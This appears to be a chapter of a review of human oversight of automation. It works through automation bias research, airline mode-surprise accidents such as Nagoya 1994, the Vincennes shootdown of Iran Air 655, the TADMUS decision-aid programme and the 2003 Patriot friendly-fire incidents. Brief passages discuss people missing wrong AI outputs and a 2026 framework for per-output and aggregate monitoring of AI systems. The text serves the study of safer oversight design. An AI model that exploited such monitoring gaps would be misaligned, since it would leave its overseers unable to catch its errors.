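Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, came much closer to the critics' view. In their account, complacency and automation bias overlap, and attention is central to both. When several tasks compete for their attention, people attend less to the automated one. They also attend less to evidence that could contradict a machine's advice, and may not take in a gauge that is in plain view. Parasuraman and Manzey report that both problems affect experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure complacency.

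They also conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This claim is stronger than the crew experiment supports, since training reduced errors of commission there. But if attention is the cause, telling operators to be careful will achieve little while they have too much else to do.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues found that more automation helped in routine work but hurt when it failed, a pattern researchers often compare to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. People also lost situation awareness as machines took over more of the work, and harm was most likely once the machine chose the action. That last finding is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Endsley and Kaber, in which automating the choice improved awareness and automating its execution hurt recovery. The pooled result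 deserves more weight than one experiment with 30 people, but designers should be wary of treating the choice of action as an exact boundary.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, tested professional operators and did not find the trade-off. Unlike a student at a personal computer, these operators normally work with crews, procedures and independent instruments, any of which might catch a failure that one person misses. Experience alone is a less convincing explanation, because Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. This is a problem for military designers, because the clearest evidence comes from simple tasks and the evidence from realistic work is thinner and less consistent.

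People also make errors of commission when using AI. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read mammograms with suggestions attributed to an AI system. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy at every level of experience, and the less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow them.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, including Onnasch, 2026) cites research published between 2019 and 2025 as evidence that people overseeing AI can miss wrong outputs and add errors of their own. The paper proposes a framework and does not report a new experiment. It separates two jobs that the older research also found difficult: taking over when the system fails, and spotting a bad output while the system appears to be working. According to the paper, success at the second depends on whether the error is detectable at all. The students in Skitka's study could check the aid against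 gauges they knew to be accurate, but someone judging the output of an opaque AI system may have nothing comparable.

Gaube and colleagues therefore want one person to watch each output as it appears and other people to watch the system's aggregate results over days or weeks. Watching the aggregate results could reveal that a classifier keeps labelling one type of friendly aircraft as hostile, but only after it has made the mistake several times.

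## Automation surprise in airline cockpits

An operator can watch a machine closely and still be wrong about what it will do next. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from airliners. According to a National Academies chapter on automating air traffic control, researchers have learned most of what they know about people and automation from cockpit studies, and a smaller part from factories and process plants.

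### Why the evidence came from airliners

As microprocessors were reaching the cockpit, Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA's Ames Research Center argued in *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980) that engineers could now automate most of a pilot's tasks and needed to ask which ones they should automate. They suspected that airliners might already have more automation than was good for safety.

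Airlines had strong reasons to keep automating. According to one analysis that Wiener and Curry cite, a 3% fuel saving could raise a large carrier's profits by 23%. Some of the equipment also saved lives. After Congress required ground-proximity warnings in 1974, far fewer airliners flew into terrain, although pilots complained about false alarms.

But automation could also start an accident. In 1979 a twin-engined Swift Aire airliner took off from Los Angeles with a device that turns a propeller's blades edge-on to the wind when its engine loses power. It was meant to stop pilots from shutting down the wrong engine in an emergency. A broken hose in the device's sensing mechanism triggered it on the right engine, which was running normally. The crew then shut down the left engine, the only one still driving the aircraft, and people died when the aircraft ditched.

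Wiener and Curry could draw on public accident reports, incident reports to NASA, simulator studies and interviews with crews. Military designers probably had no comparable record, since air-defence crews rarely fire at anything and armed forces publish less about their mistakes, so they borrowed evidence from civil aviation. McDaniel wrote *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation* for the US Air Force and took his main examples of failed monitoring from three airliner accidents. In each, all three crew members became absorbed in one problem while a worse one developed. A fighter pilot often has nobody else to keep watch. McDaniel considered the fighter the hardest case and doubted that automation that worked in other systems would work there.

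Findings from airline cockpits transfer more easily to military transports, which fly much like airliners. An Air Force major wrote *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) for the command that operates these transports, though he thought its findings applied to highly automated military systems in general.

Wiener and Curry also asked whether an automatic system that is about to change the aircraft's configuration should make the change and inform the pilot, or wait until he acknowledges it. This question underlies approval and veto designs. They also asked whether the system should give the reason for the change, and left both questions for later research.

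### How a surprise develops

An autopilot has several modes, and the same input can mean different things in each. In January 1992 the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg wanted to descend at an angle of about three degrees. Olson explains that the autopilot was in a mode that treated their entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. At 140 knots, a three-degree descent is only about 740 feet per minute. The aircraft hit the ground several miles short of the runway.

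Modes can also change without a command from the pilot. *Airbus 300B4-622R*, an accident study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, includes the case of an Air France Boeing 747 landing in Tahiti in 1993. At a set point on the approach, the automation began a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. The pilot held the throttles back by hand and landed anyway, but one lever slipped from his grip and moved to full thrust, and the aircraft ran off the runway into a lagoon.

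That pilot at least knew what he was fighting. A quieter change, which Olson describes in the flight-management computers of several Boeing airliners, can go unnoticed for some time. The computer stores the route and guides the autopilot along it:

1. The pilot programs a descent with altitude limits at certain points.
2. Air traffic control moves the flight to a parallel runway and expects it to keep to the same limits.
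3. The pilot enters the new runway, and the software deletes the limits. Its designers assumed that a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction, which needs a new descent plan.
4. The pilot checks that the computer has accepted the new runway, which it has. Nothing prominent shows that the limits have gone.
5. The aircraft passes one of the points at the wrong altitude.

Here the equipment works and the pilot checks for the change he expected, but the software has also made another. The first clear sign of trouble is the aircraft's behaviour, and by then he may have little time to work out the cause. Weapon crews can misread a system's state in the same way, as the confusion over launcher status in the second Patriot incident of 2003 later showed.

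### What pilots knew about their automation

In a 1992 survey on the flight-management system by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who study how people work with complex machines, most pilots said that the automation had surprised them. Olson cites the same research as finding that pilots often did not understand how the system worked or how to correct it when it did something they did not want. A survey like this shows that surprises are a common experience, but not how often they happen per flight or how many were dangerous.

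Sarter and Woods's 1997 study collected pilots' experiences with the A320. Pilots made fewer wrong control inputs than before, since the automation did more of the flying, but they more often failed to step in when they should have. They had also moved away from scanning all the instruments in turn, and instead looked at particular indications to confirm that the automation was doing what they expected. A pilot who checks this way can quickly notice that an expected change has not happened, but is likely to miss an extra change, because they have no reason to look for one.

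More training on the automation helps only partly, because pilots may learn a procedure and then fail to recall it in flight, especially if they seldom use it. Researchers call this inert knowledge. Olson gives the example of programming a holding pattern.

### Nagoya, 26 April 1994

China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300 from Taipei, was approaching Nagoya after dark with the copilot flying by hand. He accidentally triggered the "GO lever" on the throttles, which starts a go-around. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) gives the times of what followed:

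| Seconds after the lever | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Thrust rises, at about 1,070 feet |
| 13 | Both autopilots engage |
| 31 | The stabiliser is close to its nose-up limit |
| about 43 | The autopilots are off again |
| 57 | The captain takes over, at about 510 feet |
| 66 | The captain calls "Go lever", thrust increases and the aircraft climbs steeply |
| 86 | The aircraft reaches about 1,730 feet and its nose drops |
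| 100 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

Two surfaces on the tail control the aircraft's pitch. The stabiliser is the large horizontal surface, and the elevator is a smaller one that the pilot moves with the control column. The two normally stay closely aligned. At Nagoya the copilot pushed the column forward to get back down to the landing path, which moved the elevator nose-down. The autopilots were in go-around mode, so they moved the stabiliser nose-up to make the aircraft climb. While he kept pushing, the elevator hid much of the stabiliser's effect.

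A push of more than 15 kilograms on the column disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but not in the land and go-around modes. In those two modes, a hard push overrode the autopilot's control of the elevator but left the autopilot in control of the stabiliser. The copilot's push would have given him full control in another mode, but here it worked against a surface about three times the size of the elevator. The FAA quotes a caution in the flight manual about this danger.

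The cockpit gave the crew little help. The indicators and trim wheels that showed the stabiliser's position were on the pedestal between the pilots, out of view when they looked ahead and hard to read in the dark. The designers had set the audible warning of stabiliser movement not to sound while the autopilot was in command. The copilot tried to relieve the force on his control column with its trim switch, but the switch had no effect with the autopilot engaged.

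The autopilots had been off for about 14 seconds when the captain took over, but the stabiliser was still near its limit, where they had moved it. By then the aircraft had slowed, and its stall protection had automatically increased thrust, which raised the nose further because the engines hang below the wings. The captain pushed the column as far as it would go, and the resistance surprised him. Nine seconds after taking control, he gave up the landing and called for a go-around. With more thrust, the nose rose to about 53 degrees and the aircraft stalled.

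Olson blames the crew's difficulty partly on their inability to determine the mode. The flight record does not fit this well. The captain noticed that the copilot had triggered the lever, told him to disengage it, and warned him twice that the aircraft was in go-around mode, but he apparently did not know what the mode was doing to the stabiliser. It was also not obvious how to leave the mode, because the crew had to select a different one, and selecting land mode, the natural choice during a landing, did not disengage go-around mode.

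FlightGlobal reported that the commission blamed the design of the flight-control computers as well as the crew and their training. Airbus had known of the problem. On three earlier flights, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, crews had pushed against the autopilot and driven the stabiliser the wrong way. In the 1991 case, near Moscow, the crew thought throughout that the autopilot was still engaged. The nose rose to about 88 degrees, and the aircraft climbed and descended steeply four times before they recovered.

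In June 1993 Airbus offered a modification that let pilots disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet by pushing on the controls with more than 15 kilograms of force. Airbus classed the change as "recommended", and China Airlines put it off until the computers next needed repair. The Nagoya aircraft was above 400 feet the whole time its autopilots were on, so the modification would probably have disconnected them early if the copilot pushed hard enough.

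In August 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board wrote to the FAA asking for an autopilot disconnect that worked in every mode and at every altitude, and for an alert whenever the stabiliser moved, regardless of the cause (NTSB, 1994). By the end of the year, French and American regulators had required changes to the computers.

### Pilots who approved the wrong thing

At Nagoya the automation moved the stabiliser without the pilots' approval, so the obvious remedy is to require human approval before a machine acts. Wesley Olson, the Air Force major, had already tested that remedy with Sarter, his doctoral supervisor.

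In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to air traffic control clearances. The automation proposed how to carry out each clearance, and the pilots could refuse. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some descents, the clearance itself contained goals that could not be met together. In others, the clearance was sound but the automation proposed the wrong way to carry it out, and the pilot had to notice the error in the proposal.

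The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the proposed actions go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the clearance was sound but the automation would carry it out incorrectly. As with the deleted altitude limits, they were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed the misses to poor feedback combined with the pilots' difficulty predicting what the system would do.

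Olson's later paper adds details from his 1999 simulator research. Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page containing evidence of one error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Another clearance told pilots to "descend" to an altitude above their current one. Pilots whose system loaded clearances automatically were less likely to notice the contradiction. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some of them started troubleshooting the autopilot, which they assumed was faulty.

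Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were less likely to detect the system's inappropriate behaviour than pilots with either fewer or more hours. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet gained enough experience to make up for it.

These pilots were qualified and knew the aircraft. Unlike Skitka's students, they were not following advice that plain instruments contradicted. They actively gave their approval, but many misunderstood what the machine was about to do. A pilot can read a proposal carefully and still approve a mistake if the proposal does not make its consequences clear.

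The experiment did not include a veto, so its result does not favour the veto over approval. A pilot who cannot see what is wrong with a proposal will not veto it either. Approval still has the advantage for proposals that the operator never reaches.

A person with a veto must also decide when to object. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied a proposed form of air traffic control in which pilots choose more of their own flight paths and the controller steps in only for exceptions. They call the controller's position a dilemma, because a controller who objects early may have little evidence that anything is wrong, while one who waits for the evidence may have too little time to act.

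### What designers learned

One of McDaniel's rules for fighters is that the pilot must be able to determine the status of any function, either from a continuous display or by asking for it. The A300 arguably met that standard, since the pedestal showed the stabiliser's position, but such a display mainly helps a pilot who already suspects a problem with the stabiliser.

Olson also wanted automation to show why it was acting as well as what it was doing, and to announce what it would do next, especially before a change of mode. He recommended using colour, flashing or sound to draw the pilot's attention to changes, and replacing columns of numbers with pictures where pilots have to judge a flight path. In recommendations that the FAA (2022) reproduces, the Nagoya commission also wanted the manual to explain how changes on the mode display corresponded to changes in the aircraft.

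The evidence supports better feedback more strongly than it supports having the machine announce its actions in advance. Pilots in Olson and Sarter's study received the machine's proposals before it acted and still missed many of the conflicts. Olson concludes that having a second pilot confirm each entry adds little, because both pilots tend to understand the situation in the same way.

Another remedy is to have fewer automatic changes for pilots to keep track of. Olson does not ask for this in general, because he accepts the argument that the main problem is inadequate feedback rather than too much automation, and he thinks capable systems will often have to be complex. Yet the deleted altitude limits suggest that some automatic changes are not worth the trouble they cause. If the software kept the limits until the pilot chose to remove them, the pilot would not have to discover that they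 were gone.

The repair after Nagoya made a hard push on the column have the same effect in go-around mode as in most other modes, so the pilot could take control without noticing a display or working out the mode first. This seems the most dependable of the lessons. However, the repair would not return an out-of-position stabiliser to its proper setting, so current stall training has pilots disconnect the automation and then push the nose down, using the trim as needed.

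Regulators accepted much of the diagnosis. The FAA rewrote its rules on autopilots, and in 2011 it proposed that cockpits should help crews detect and manage their own errors. But new rules do not prove that surprises became rarer, and the evidence for most of the individual remedies still comes more from accidents and simulator studies than from measured improvements in airline operations.

McDaniel's scale of automation includes a veto design, in which the machine acts after a fixed delay unless the pilot overrides it. His rules require a display of the time remaining whenever there is a delay. For firing weapons, he required at least the pilot's "informed consent", so a chance to object was not enough. His rules do not include a way to check that consent is informed. One way to check is Olson and Sarter's method of putting known faults into the machine's proposals and counting how many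 the operators refuse.

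## The USS Vincennes and the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* fired two missiles at an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. Its captain, Will Rogers, believed he was defending the ship against an F-14 fighter. The ship's computers tracked the airliner accurately from take-off, but the crew gave one another false reports about it, and people authorised the launch. The pilots at Nagoya, by contrast, struggled against their automation.

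### How Aegis divides the work

*Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides the ship's own missiles towards them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe settings that give the computer more or less of the work:

| Setting | What Aegis does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Shows the track and its data | Decides whether the track is friendly, unknown or hostile |
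| Identification doctrine | Labels the track from its position, speed, course and transponder reply | Can still do the same work by hand |
| Auto SM | Picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew | Orders each engagement |
| Auto-Special | Fires at targets that meet set criteria | Can halt the engagement |

Auto SM requires the crew to approve an engagement, while Auto-Special lets the system fire unless the crew vetoes it, much like Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes. A crew can also automate identification while keeping the decision to fire.

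The public version of the Navy's inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), leaves its section on combat-system doctrine blank, so it does not show which settings were on that morning. But in its account of the launch, people acted at each step. Rogers turned a firing key. The missile supervisor asked for spoken confirmation of the order to engage, received it, and pressed a button marked "firing authorize". The ship's one working close-in gun, a last defence against missiles, was in an automatic mode, but "hold fire" was on to keep it from shooting.

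### Seven minutes

At 06:43 GMT, *Vincennes* and the frigate *Elmer Montgomery* opened fire on Iranian gunboats, including a group that had shot at the cruiser's helicopter. Four minutes later, Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian military. It was 27 minutes late, and its route led towards the two ships.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the aircraft's position second by second. He combined them with the crew's testimony:

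| Time (GMT) | Range (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | In the ship's combat centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | not given | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | He announces a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells its task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
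| 06:52 | 20 | about 10,000 | Rogers holds fire and has a fire-control radar pointed at the aircraft |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Soon afterwards, reports of falling altitude begin |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 | It hits the aircraft |

The F-14 report came from a transponder reading. When a ship queries an aircraft by radio, the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Any aircraft can send Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 sent Mode III code 6760 throughout, and Aegis recorded no other code from it. But the identification supervisor also saw Mode II code 1100, which US intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s.

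The operator saw the code on a separate unit that picks up replies from one chosen range. Selecting an aircraft on the console did not make the unit track that aircraft's range, and for almost 90 seconds he left it set to Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far, and Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft parked at the airport. As with the airliner software that deleted altitude limits, an operator could easily misjudge what one entry had changed elsewhere in the system.

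The second error concerned altitude. Rogers received correct figures until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer relaying data over the command circuit, began to report that it was descending. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report. The coordinator's console showed the altitude rising. So did the console of Rogers's chief air-defence adviser, who passed the reports on without looking at it and later told investigators that he had "no reason to doubt them".

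The ship's radio warnings to the aircraft also gave its correct altitude, which was 4,000 feet at 06:49, 7,000 at 06:51 and 10,000 at 06:52. Shortly after someone on the ship read out these rising altitudes, others reported that the aircraft was descending.

Rogers weighed his staff's advice before acting on it. When his adviser asked to fire at 20 miles, he waited because the ship had detected no radar emissions to match a fighter. When one officer called out that the aircraft might be an airliner, Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. The task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, agreed to the engagement but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Less had no usable data link to check the identification, so he relied on the ship's mistaken one.

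The captain of the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, judged the aircraft no threat because of its path, its lack of radar emissions, an F-14's limited ability to attack a ship, and precedent. Two of his crew recalled recognising the aircraft as a regular pilgrim flight and telling the ship's tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing them.

### Stress, displays and command

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the crew's reports differed from the tapes. They attributed the difference to "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The coordinator was sure an F-14 was attacking, so he may have perceived the descent that an attack would involve.

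The crew had reasons to expect a hostile aircraft. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the US frigate *Stark* the year before. In the previous month, US ships in the area had issued 150 radio challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Yet most aircraft overhead were not military, as more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week.

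Flight 655 did not answer the warnings, which seemed to confirm that it was a threat. Fogarty thought its pilots were probably too busy climbing after take-off to monitor the distress frequency, and he criticised the warnings for not making clear which aircraft they were addressing.

Stress is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect. The two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed. Fogarty also suggested a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have called out ranges, which fall as an aircraft approaches, and listeners took them for altitudes, or that he may have confused the two readings himself. The crew's memories do not settle which explanation is right. Several people remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet at or before launch, but the tapes show it passing that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, while it was falling into the sea.

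The displays made the error harder to catch. Senior officers worked from four large screens that could not show altitude in real time, and Rogers had his set to show the gunboats. Altitude appeared only as a number on individual consoles, so an officer had to remember one reading and compare it with a later one to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. A large screen also showed the airliner's 20-mile-wide corridor as a single line. Flight 655 was well inside the corridor, about three miles from its centre, but Rogers considered its distance from the line suspicious.

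The way Rogers had organised his crew removed another check. He had seated his most trusted air-defence officer beside him as an adviser and filled that officer's usual post with a less experienced officer who had not completed the formal qualification. The adviser also had to radio reports on the surface and air situation to headquarters. Fogarty found that the coordinator thought the new officer was weak and took on a leading role himself.

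General George Crist, head of US Central Command, added that Rogers practised "command by negation", in which subordinates act on their own unless the commander objects. This has the same weakness as a human veto over a machine. Rogers could overrule his adviser's account of the air threat only if he had another source of information, and he was busy with the boats.

These explanations are compatible: expectation would explain why people believed the F-14 report, while the displays and the division of duties explain why so few checked it. Comparing *Vincennes* with *Sides* does not help to separate the explanations, because the crew of *Sides* was not in the gun battle and had a different view of the aircraft.

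### What the inquiry left open

Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on Aegis data alone. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as a failure that occurred even though Navy training favoured human judgement, unlike the Army's approach with Patriot. But they overstate the evidence when they claim that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. It recorded a climbing aircraft with a Mode III code, which Iranian military aircraft sometimes used too.

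The press simply blamed human error, as in Time's *blaming men not machines*. Crowe also wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed". He listed its displays among its strengths but recommended redesigning them so that vital data would stand out. If the system's job included conveying information to the crew, accurate sensors alone did not mean it had performed well.

The inquiry's reviewers also disagreed about which mistakes mattered. Crist thought the false report that the aircraft was descending "may have been pivotal" and issued a letter of censure to the adviser for passing it on unchecked. Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, had the letter withdrawn on Crowe's recommendation.

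Crowe argued that even without the F-14 label the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and that Rogers had every right to connect it with the gunboats until proved otherwise. "The proof never came," he wrote. A person had to approve the launch, but at the earlier stage of identification the default worked as it does under a veto, and the hostile label stood unless somebody disproved it within minutes. If Crowe is right, better altitude reports might not have saved the airliner, and changing the default might have done more.

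Other criticisms concern the inquiry itself. Fogarty was a senior officer of Central Command, whose forces he was investigating. He had no flight recorder from Iran, and the tapes could not show what Rogers and his adviser had on their displays. The first public account was also wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had said the aircraft was diving, outside its corridor and flying at more than 500 miles per hour. The tapes show the aircraft's speed as about 383 knots, but the ship reported 445 knots, or about 512 miles per hour, which may be where Crowe's figure came from.

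Fandom's *Iran Air Flight 655* reports that some analysts blame Rogers and US commanders for reckless and aggressive behaviour. Fogarty's findings offer some support for this criticism, since *Vincennes* headed for the gunboats at high speed and the resulting battle took up most of Rogers's attention. But Fogarty also found that the boats had fired first, at the helicopter, and that Rogers was prepared to break off until the boats closed on his ships. Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no discipline.

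### The TADMUS programme

Fogarty and Crist both asked for research on stress aboard warships. The Office of Naval Technology sponsored the Navy's programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). The Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego and the Naval Training Systems Center in Orlando ran it jointly.

Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) explain in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* that TADMUS responded to *Stark* as well as *Vincennes*. The captain of *Stark* had held fire on an aircraft that then attacked, while Rogers had fired on a harmless one. Making crews more cautious about firing would reduce the second kind of error but increase the first. The researchers wanted to help crews tell hostile aircraft from harmless ones, and their central hypothesis was that displays designed around how experts already think would reduce errors.

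Altitude alone often could not show whether an aircraft was a threat. Hutchins and colleagues describe aircraft above 20,000 feet as generally not a threat, those below 10,000 feet as more of a threat, and those in between as much harder to judge. Flight 655 was in that middle range when Rogers fired.

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, describe the programme's study of ships' captains and their tactical action officers. In 87% of exchanges about what was happening, officers matched events to patterns they had met before, and in 12% they built a story to explain the evidence. In baseline simulator tests, officers also made mistakes much like those on *Vincennes*. They remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, mixed up track numbers, and kept their first judgement of a contact whatever they learned later.

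The resulting prototype had six displays, which Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe:

| Display | What it shows | Intended benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | Labelled current data and a threat assessment | Easier reading of key figures |
| Track history | A graph of past altitude, range, speed and course, with weapon ranges | No need to remember earlier values |
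| Response manager | The earliest and latest useful moment for each planned action | Fewer forgotten warnings and defensive steps |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against a judgement, and the assumptions it needs | Less attachment to the first explanation |
| Comparison to normal values | How well the contact fits a typical threat or non-threat | Support for matching patterns |
| Priority list and alerts | All contacts needing attention, in order of urgency | Fewer overlooked contacts |

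The designers mostly avoided displays that gave officers instructions without reasons. They also kept the raw data available, because officers wanted to see it before deciding to engage. Still, the prototype labelled contacts as threats or non-threats, so a wrong label could mislead officers much as the aid misled Skitka's students.

Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype with eight expert teams in a simulated combat centre. Each team worked through four peacekeeping scenarios crowded with ambiguous contacts, two with its usual displays and two with the prototype added, in a balanced order. With the prototype, teams needed fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. All three differences were significant. Observers who checked once a minute found the officers attending to the prototype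 66% of the time.

These results suggest that the displays helped officers follow events, although with only eight teams the researchers could not tell which displays were responsible. The comparison with normal values, the display designed most directly for pattern matching, was unpopular, and the researchers dropped it. The revised version added an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Extra defensive action against real threats addresses the error made on *Stark*, but none of the three measures counts wrongful attacks on neutral aircraft, which was the error on *Vincennes*.

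TADMUS also worked on training. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe a self-paced system for training tactical decision-making, developed when budget cuts and smaller crews were moving more training onto ships. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes a plan to test the displays together with team training in the programme's last phase.

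## The Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. The military calls this fratricide. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each engagement (an approval design), and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it (a veto design). The shootdowns are therefore rare evidence of how people supervise such a weapon in war, but the Army's inquiry is classified and outsiders know it mainly from quotations.

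### A mode built for nuclear war

Hawley first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode it was only slightly more automated than Hawk, the system before it, but automatic mode was a much larger change. When he asked where its engagement logic had come from, one of the contractor's engineers said they had adapted it from Safeguard, the first operational US defence against ballistic missiles. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once it had permission to start, its computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley considers that a reasonable choice for Safeguard, because people would accept very high risks in a nuclear war.

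Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where the computer is much more likely to mistake one kind of object for another. Hawley judged its logic too "brittle" for this, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. He also objected that automatic mode was almost all or nothing, giving operators few chances to influence an engagement as it developed.

When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it at first told units not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. But from 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to direct each step. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns, and the Army was confident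 in the mode after the war.

In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper that applied the research on automation to air defence, and he urged the Army's system and training developers to be cautious about automatic mode. He did not persuade them, and by 2002, Kahn and colleagues report, an Army manual had made automatic mode the default. Hawley would keep the mode available, since a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot. He objects that the Army used the same setting in a different kind of war without asking what had changed.

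### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem airbase in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They queried the track with IFF ("identification friend or foe"), the transponder system by which military aircraft identify themselves, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and the interceptor killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

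The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that some failures of this kind gave the aircrew no warning. The battery could not use a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, because it had not loaded the codes. Patriot's computer also counted a missing IFF reply as evidence that a track was hostile. So when the Patriot crew queried the aircraft and got no reply, they were mostly repeating a test that the computer had already used to classify the track.

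The computer's other criteria were very broad, because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than on those Iraq was known to have. The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that seeing the wider air picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. It calls the battery "autonomous" because it was cut off, not because it fired automatically.

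Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer was likely to reclassify it as its flight path changed. According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report on the Army's programme for fitting its systems to soldiers, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, and neither source states when its interval begins. In a minute the crew might have asked the neighbouring battery what it could see, but in ten seconds they could have done little more than accept or reject the symbol.

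The sources also leave unclear which mode the battery was using. The British summary says that the crew launched the missile, which suggests approval. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot, but Hawley blames reliance on automatic mode for both shootdowns. If the British account is literally right, the Tornado shootdown was a failure of approval, in which the crew accepted a wrong label that they had almost no means of checking.

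### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the first shootdown, commanders wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before the system fired. They could have switched to semi-automatic mode, but they left the batteries in automatic mode and put the launchers on standby, so the system could decide to engage but could not fire.

| Engagement mode | Launchers | What the system does with a track it has labelled a ballistic missile |
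|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Ready | Waits until an operator authorises the shot |
| Automatic | Ready | Fires unless an operator stops it |
| Automatic | Standby | Holds fire until a launcher becomes ready, then fires unless an operator stops it |

This turned a veto design into an improvised approval design, in which the act of approval was to make a launcher ready. Hawley describes how it failed on 2 April:

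1. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director, the officer controlling the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare for a possible engagement.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired.
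4. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker near the target and destroys it by collision. There was no ballistic missile for the seeker to find, but there was an F/A-18.

The aircraft's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*.

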